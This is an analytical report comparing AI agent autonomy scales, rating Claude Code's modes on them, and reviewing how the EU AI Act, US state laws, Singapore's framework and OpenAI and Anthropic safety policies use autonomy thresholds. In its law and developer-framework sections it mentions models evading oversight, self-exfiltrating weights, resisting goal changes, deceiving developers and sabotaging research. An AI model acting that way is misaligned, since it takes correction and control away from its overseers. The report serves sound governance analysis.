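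### Autonomy in an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate agents without running them, which is cheaper than testing them and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during a test. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, and looked for settings in the code that affect five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer orchestrates the agents' interactions, whether a human stays in the loop, and whether anyone can observe what the system does.

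Each attribute has a lower, a middle and a higher level of autonomy. The evidence for the human-in-the-loop attribute is a single parameter, set to "always", "terminate" or "never", that determines when the program waits for human input. Seven of the ten applications studied scored at the higher level on this attribute, and eight did on the actions attribute, usually because they could execute arbitrary code.

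Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that the framework's own settings don't reveal. Code inspection also cannot show how an agent behaves with real users. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on which actions need approval, so counting approvals would not settle it.

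*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also grades systems by how the program works, but its five levels depend on how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the first level, the program simply prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, the model creates and executes new code.

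"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" opposes only the top level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, because one mistake can cause others over many steps, and because an outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever access it has. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could also override human control. They acknowledge that some benefits grow with autonomy too, such as the help an agent can give its user, but they judge that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

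Feng and colleagues are less categorical, conceding that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases but arguing that careful development may be justified inside a closed environment, or where a user's interventions would make the result worse. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because an L5 agent confined to a simulation operates within predefined constraints. It therefore isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, and their proposal would not forbid it. How much the proposal forbids depends heavily on which constraints count, and it would forbid very little if any sandbox were enough.

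### Scales of 2026

Several scales from 2026 each adapt the levels of driving automation to one kind of work. *Data Agents* (2026) has six levels for systems that manage and analyse data, and human supervision becomes unnecessary at L4. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also has six levels, based on how much humans intervene in the scientific process. The paper notes that these levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. However, a level 5 system must identify important problems and create new concepts. Removing human approval steps would not give a system these abilities, so the top of the scale measures capability as well as human intervention. Zheng and colleagues avoid mixing the two by rating capability on a separate scale, on which some of the most advanced coding tools reach the fourth of five levels.

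Scales also differ on whether asking for help indicates more autonomy or less. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky on which an L3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. The agents in that study sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, so the paper places them at L2. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that turns to its user more often has a lower level. *ASTELD* (2026) uses a scale from the European think tank Interface and puts the agent program OpenClaw as high as L4 because it can break down complex goals and execute them from end to end. An agent that did this without noticing its own limits would be at L4 on Interface's scale and L2 on Mirsky's.

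### One coding agent on three scales

To show how far the scales diverge, we rate Claude Code on each one as it fixes a failing software test, in Manual mode and in auto mode. The ratings below are ours, based on each paper's criteria.

| Scale | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (L1 to L5) | L1 or L2 | L4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) | A.2 | A.4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues (five levels) | Fourth or top | Fourth or top |

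Manual mode fits Feng and colleagues' L1 in that the agent does not execute an action it has suggested until the user approves it. However, L1 also leaves the planning to the user, whereas Claude Code plans the repair itself and the programmer remains free to take over, as at L2. The programmer's role of approving actions also resembles L4. Auto mode is easier to place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the classifier blocks an action, the model usually finds another way or asks the user, so the user is needed mainly when something obstructs the work.

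On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system whose principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control appears to be at A.2. Auto mode looks more like A.4, where the system does everything by itself in certain circumstances and has human oversight in others. But they rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet A.3 because it can execute long sequences of actions without direct supervision, regardless of what a particular user permits. On that basis, the rating would be the same in both modes.

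The mode makes no difference on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. In both modes, the model writes code and the program runs it, which matches the description of the top level. The definition in their text adds "beyond predefined constraints". Both modes have constraints, so under that definition the agent would be one level lower, among multi-step agents. Switching modes with a keystroke therefore changes the agent's level by two or three on one scale, by two on another and not at all on this one.

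### What people permit in practice

Usage data show how much autonomy people give a product within the limits of its settings. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 study covered millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's public API. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed, according to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary.

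Anthropic found that experienced users use automatic approval more, but this may be partly because the heaviest users were readier to delegate from the start. Anthropic based the finding on people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic published further figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule exempting some shell commands from approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

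Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people gradually stop reading the prompts.

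These results pose a problem for scales based on the user's role. In Manual mode the programmer formally controls every action but may supervise very little. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping" at L4, but the testers apparently did it at what would be L1 or L2. Because these scales count only the user's involvement, replacing the programmer's approval with a classifier raises the agent's level even if the classifier stops more dangerous commands. The results also weaken the general claim that risk grows as users give up control, at least where they were hardly using that control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

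### Levels as triggers, and autonomy certificates

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort agents that companies build for internal use, and prescribes stricter controls at higher levels. A legislature could similarly attach a duty to every agent at L4 or above. The levels are only ordinal, but this is not a serious obstacle because a single cut-off needs only a ranking. The rule would have to name its scale, because "level 4" means different things on different scales.

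*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to define levels more exactly by using numerical conditions. To reach its second level, a system's rate of self-improvement, measured as capability gained per unit of resources, must stay above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. At the third level, the rate must reach a minimum that assessors publish before the audit. These conditions make it easier to settle disputes about a particular system, but someone still has to choose the seven-day period and the minimum rate.

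The harder problem is that one product can have several levels of autonomy. A Claude Code user can change the mode with a keystroke, and the program automatically returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A duty that depended on the current level could begin and end several times in an afternoon.

Feng and colleagues argue that because autonomy is a design decision, a developer can commit to a maximum level and an outside body can certify it. Their proposed *autonomy certificate* states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent will behave at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, runs its own tests and either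 issues the certificate or asks for changes. If a new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, the developer has to renew it.

Certifying a maximum level solves the problem of switching, since changes below the maximum don't matter, but the maximum has to cover every mode the product offers. For Claude Code that includes the bypass mode, so its certificate would be little guide to its autonomy when a programmer approves each command. The developer's design also only partly determines the level, because end-users help to choose the mode of interaction, as Morris and colleagues point out. The exemption rules in Anthropic's data are an example. Certificates suit company installations, where administrators can disable auto mode or fix a default for everyone, much better than personal ones, whose owners can add tools and rules at any time.

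The *assisted evaluation* that Feng and colleagues suggest measures an agent's capability as well as the design decision it is meant to isolate, which is how much of a role the user has. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it counts as L5 if its score reaches a chosen pass mark. If it fails, a user provides approvals, then advice, and then more active help in further rounds until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that always stops to ask will fail the first round, as it should. But an incompetent agent designed to run unattended will also fail, and the test will give it a lower level even though its design leaves the user no role.

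Even an accurate autonomy level is an unreliable guide to danger. Feng and colleagues conclude that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the tools used, not on who authorised it. A duty that began at L5 would cover an agent confined to a simulation but not an L4 agent that could delete a company's production database after one careless approval.

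## How laws use autonomy to trigger stricter duties

In the EU's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier models, some provisions use autonomy to adjust how much a company must do once something else has triggered a duty. Others treat it as evidence that a model needs stricter rules, or as part of the harm that a company must guard against. None sets a numbered level of autonomy at which a duty begins.

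### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act mentions autonomy most directly in its rules for *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

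The phrase refers to autonomy in operation, but the Act does not set a scale for it or specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs. Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

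More autonomy calls for a different kind of oversight as well as more of it. Suppose an employer has one system that ranks job applicants for a recruiter and another that rejects the weakest applicants by itself. With the ranking system, the main danger is automation bias, where the recruiter accepts every ranking without thinking. Article 14(4) specifically mentions systems that give recommendations in its point on this bias. The second system leaves the recruiter no decision to make, so the employer needs a way to notice bad rejections, reverse them and halt the system.

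Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and a system is high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Its degree of autonomy does not affect this classification. The applicant-ranking system is high-risk even if the recruiter checks every result. A coding agent that repairs software overnight does not become high-risk by running unattended, because it has no such use or role.

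Article 6(3) of the Act qualifies this by exempting a system with a listed use from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. A smaller role in the decision can thus remove the duty altogether. However, the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a program that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would still be high-risk.

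The most precise limit on autonomy in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. An inspector can check how many people confirmed a match, but the rule does not measure how well they reviewed it.

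That difference matters for all of Article 14, because Article 14(1) requires *effective* oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained operator, but it would not detect the kind of careless approval Anthropic found among its paid testers. An experiment could detect it, but the provider would have to recruit reviewers, plant errors and decide what detection rate is good enough.

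The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delayed Article 14, mainly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027). Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were already in service. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements take effect only through sectoral legislation, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI-controlled industrial machine.

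The Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to the Act only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, but another code already covers generative AI systems based on general-purpose models. Most current agents fit that description, so it is unclear which code applies to an ordinary agent. The choice of code affects which body may assess the agent, not what its provider must do. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and considers the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents.

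### Systemic risk and Annex XIII

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Its strictest model rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable or most widely used models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two grounds for this classification. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

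Annex XIII lists autonomy in point (e), together with benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, scalability and access to tools. Autonomy here mostly means a capability, because these are features of the model rather than of one customer's installation. Access to tools is a partial exception, since it often depends on what a later developer connects to the model. The other points cover the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

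The European Commission weighs these criteria together, so designation neither requires a particular degree of autonomy nor follows automatically from one. The Commission nevertheless considers that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". For example, it could designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, well below the presumption threshold, because the model can run computer networks for days without help. A model trained with the same amount of compute that can only answer questions might not be designated.

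### Why compute does most of the work

A developer can apply the compute presumption before it has a model to test. Training compute for a large language model is commonly estimated as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training. A model with 80 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens would need about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the cut-off. But according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the count also includes compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment. If those added 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply.

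Nobody can calculate a model's autonomy this way, because the developer must first train the model and then choose tasks, tools and a pass mark. Current autonomy scales give different ratings even to finished products. Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release, and it calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. A regulator that waited for a better measure would struggle to warn a developer in advance that stricter rules applied.

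Compute is an imperfect proxy because it measures what went into a model, rather than what the model can do. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match an older model trained with 10^25 operations using only 1.25 × 10^24. The new model would be just as capable of acting alone, yet the presumption would not cover it. Cheaper hardware causes a different problem, because more developers can afford to exceed the threshold even if their models are far behind the best ones.

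Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. It would have to fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch every model capable of a particular harm, but it would probably have to rise as training budgets grow if it is meant to catch the leading models. Recital 111 supports the second purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission also wants the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, and the Commission has suggested that it could change the number or add other thresholds.

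Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

### How a provider can contest the classification

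A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition on high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may include arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to substantiate these arguments, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

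The most promising case would probably be a model that was trained inefficiently and scores far below the leading models on tests. Evidence that it cannot finish long tasks without help would support the argument, especially on loss of control. But low autonomy would rarely be enough by itself, because a model that needs a person at every step could still explain to that person how to make a weapon.

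Designation under Annex XIII is harder to undo. The provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. To argue again that the Commission had overestimated the model's autonomy, a company would need new evidence, such as a later evaluation showing that the first results were wrong.

### Duties and enforcement

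Classification adds the duties in Article 55 to the documentation and copyright duties that providers of other general-purpose models have. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain if its provider breaches Articles 53 to 55.

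These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission lists these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*: requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings it has held with providers since 2025, and to use these powers where dialogue is not enough.

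According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any such fine, or any designation of a model because of its autonomy. No contested case has yet tested the claim that autonomy can be decisive.

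### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which systemic risks a provider should look for. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills much of this gap. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and *loss of control*, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

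The Code connects loss of control with behaviours such as evading oversight, self-replicating, resisting changes to the model's goals and autonomously improving AI systems. An appendix lists capabilities that signatories must consider as possible sources of risk, including operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools and automating AI research. It separately lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as features of a model's circumstances. The Code therefore distinguishes a model's ability to act autonomously from the autonomy it has in operation much more clearly than the Act's recitals do.

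Classification under Article 51, not any of the listed capabilities, brings a model under the chapter. The capabilities matter when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer normally uses its measurable risk tiers for this, such as those OpenAI wrote to meet these laws. It must apply the tiers with a *safety margin* that allows for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

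For example, suppose a developer's tier for loss of control begins when a model completes 60 per cent of a set of AI research tasks without help. A new model completes 52 per cent, but past tests have underestimated similar models by up to 10 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the developer would have to treat the new model as if it had reached the tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so a developer that chose 5 points could reach the opposite conclusion from the same result. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding with the model.

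### Autonomous conduct in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes autonomy part of its definition of *catastrophic risk*. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model evading the control of its developer or user, giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Help with weapons counts even if the model does not act autonomously.

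This definition concerns what a model does in a particular incident, not what it could do in a test or what its designers intended. It also affects large frontier developers before any incident, because they must use their published frameworks to assess whether their models could pose such a risk. The statute does not define "meaningful", so if a user approves an agent's attack on a power company's network without reading the command, a court would have to decide whether that approval was meaningful oversight.

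California requires a developer to report loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server without hurting anyone would not meet that condition, but the developer would have to report it if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's self-exfiltration, within five days. California's rule is easier to apply because injury is usually easy to establish, but the state could miss the harmless failures that would give the earliest warning.

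SB 53's compute cut-off of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The model in the earlier example, trained with about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a broader trigger, which counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this showed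 an increased risk of critical harm. That would have covered near misses, but it would also have required judging what the user had requested, which is difficult when an agent chooses its own intermediate steps.

Illinois' SB 315 also relies on cut-offs for company size and training compute. Such cut-offs spare small companies the cost of compliance and let developers tell fairly easily whether a law applies to them. But they can also exempt a small company with a highly autonomous agent from duties that a large company with a less autonomous model must meet.

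### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents they built or bought, and it sets no minimum for training compute or revenue. An organisation first assesses the task and the agent, considering factors such as the agent's level of autonomy, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, and whether its actions are reversible. The organisation then limits the agent's tools and permissions and chooses checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones.

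An agent that reads a company's sales records and drafts a report might need approval only at the end. If the company let the same agent delete records or pay suppliers, the framework would call for checkpoints before those actions, even though the underlying model had not changed. Numbered autonomy levels, by contrast, don't reflect whether an action can be undone. The framework also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works.

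The drawback of this approach is that the organisation decides for itself how much autonomy is acceptable, and the framework imposes no penalty if it decides badly. The AI Act's compute presumption is a much cruder measure of what an agent might do, but an outside authority can enforce it without first agreeing with the company on how autonomous the agent is.

### The provisions compared

| Provision | Property | Cut-off | Test | Consequence |
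|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of the system, with autonomy affecting the extent of the duty | A listed high-risk use or product; none for autonomy | Assessment of the system's use and design | Oversight measures suited to the risks, autonomy and context |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Adding up operations before deployment | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, notification and Article 55 duties |
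| AI Act, Annex XIII | Capabilities, including autonomy, and reach | None for autonomy | The Commission's overall assessment | Designation and Article 55 duties |
| Code of Practice | Capabilities linked to each systemic risk | Risk tiers that the developer defines | Evaluations, with a safety margin | Reducing unacceptable risks before proceeding |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million for large developers | Adding up operations and checking accounts | Transparency and incident reports; a published framework for large developers |
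| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Training compute and revenue | The same as California's | The same as California's | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Autonomy, access and reversibility of actions | None | The organisation's own risk assessment | Voluntary limits on permissions and human checkpoints |

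## How developers define autonomy thresholds and what crossing them requires

SB 53 and the Code of Practice let developers word their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first frameworks, written in 2023, each had a single broad threshold for autonomy. It covered abilities that a model might acquire at very different times, such as copying itself to another server, earning money to pay for computing, and improving AI models. Both companies and Google DeepMind now treat automated AI research separately from the other abilities, and their most precise thresholds are for this ability.

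### OpenAI's "Model Autonomy" category

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Model Autonomy was one of its four risk categories, with levels from Low to Critical. A model was Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably outside the company with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past OpenAI's security. It was also Critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, such as by finding and validating, without help, a way to double the efficiency of computing.

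The "or" in this definition put very different models at the same level. A model that excelled at AI research but did not know how to rent a server would be Critical, and so would a model that could commit fraud and pay for its own servers but knew nothing about training models. The developer would want to keep the fraud model from getting out, because it is mostly dangerous outside the company. The research model would be dangerous even if it never left, because it could produce more capable models faster than anyone can test them.

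OpenAI rated each model before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that rating was High or lower. OpenAI therefore had to stop developing a model rated Critical for autonomy until safeguards lowered the rating.

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, replaced Model Autonomy with narrower categories. OpenAI now tracks a capability, meaning that it sets thresholds and requires safeguards for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

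- It is plausible, with a causal pathway to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that OpenAI can build evaluations for it.
- It is severe, which OpenAI takes to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is net new, in that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could repair the harm after noticing it.

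OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category. It made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication *research categories*, which have no thresholds. These cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, for instance because the threat needs more study before anyone can measure it properly. It is reasonable to postpone a threshold for this reason, but it also means that a dangerous ability can go without one because it is hard to test.

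A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A model could have this effect without working unsupervised, so the threshold depends on how much the model helps people and only indirectly on its autonomy. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. The signs of it would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

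At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security, mainly to prevent theft of the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not done when it published the framework. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

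OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework adds three exploratory tiers for loss of control, so the company again grades a model's ability to evade human control. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, and on 30 November it proposed shared standards for developers, so the 2025 levels may not last much longer.

### Anthropic's retreat from a replication threshold

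Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set a threshold for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, where adaptation roughly means coping with obstacles without help. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and a model that crossed the threshold would have needed the stricter ASL-3 measures.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a *checkpoint*: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching the checkpoint led to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not automatically raise the required standard. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had already swapped the policy's placeholder tasks for ones it considered a stronger test of work of this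 length.

Anthropic explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that replication abilities at the level it first considered did not justify ASL-3, and changed the policy. A model that can do an afternoon's programming is far from being able to support itself on rented servers. The ability was still worth monitoring, so Anthropic kept a test for it but attached a weaker consequence to passing.

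The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic was concerned that such models could cause rapid and unpredictable progress that outpaced its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. A model could reach the lower threshold but not the higher one, since a company might automate all its entry-level research work and still lack the chips or good ideas to scale much faster.

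Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold required an *affirmative case*, a documented argument that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had mitigated them. Anthropic required this because the threat it had in mind at this level was mostly sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, which stronger security for the model's weights would do little to prevent.

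According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed some flexibility. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

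### Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, appears to be the latest. The company has been considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

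Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two for autonomy. One of the autonomy thresholds is for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) called it "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" but defined it the same way. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

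This definition appears in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and it combines the two. It covers the model's capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge as well as reliance and access, which depend on how an organisation uses the model. The same model could therefore be below the threshold when it answers a shop's customers and above it when it writes the training code for its successor. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside large AI companies in the near term, because a model there could manipulate both the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

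The threshold depends only on what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or by accident, so a model can meet it without showing any sign of wanting to cause harm. This makes the threshold easy to meet, so the response can be light at first. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, and accepts that the argument may be simple and rest on what the systems cannot do. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, the developer would need to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people.

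Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims cover how likely severe misalignment is and whether Anthropic would catch its effects. The company still puts the argument under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1", although that category is no longer a threshold.

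The other threshold covers automated research and development in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. It considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds.

The substitution condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. If these employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the condition. Without a cost limit, the condition could cover a system too expensive to use at scale. Because the models must be able to replace all of these employees, the condition would not be met if models did 95 per cent of the research but people still had to choose which questions to pursue.

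The acceleration condition is met when there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to the automation of AI research, even if people are still involved.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic has rewritten the acceleration condition twice. In version 3.0, the condition was that AI compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that overall AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that each researcher had become twice as productive. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified the first meaning.

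The difference is large because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress consists of a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means roughly an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold increase.

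Now suppose that AI tools double every researcher's productivity instead. On a generous assumption, algorithms would then improve twice as fast, by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a year. But more productive researchers do not by themselves make more chips, so computing power would still grow threefold, and the total would be 9 × 3 = 27, far short of 81. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers with twice as many ideas would have to share the same computers to test them. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A company could therefore truthfully report that its researchers were twice as productive and still be far below the threshold.

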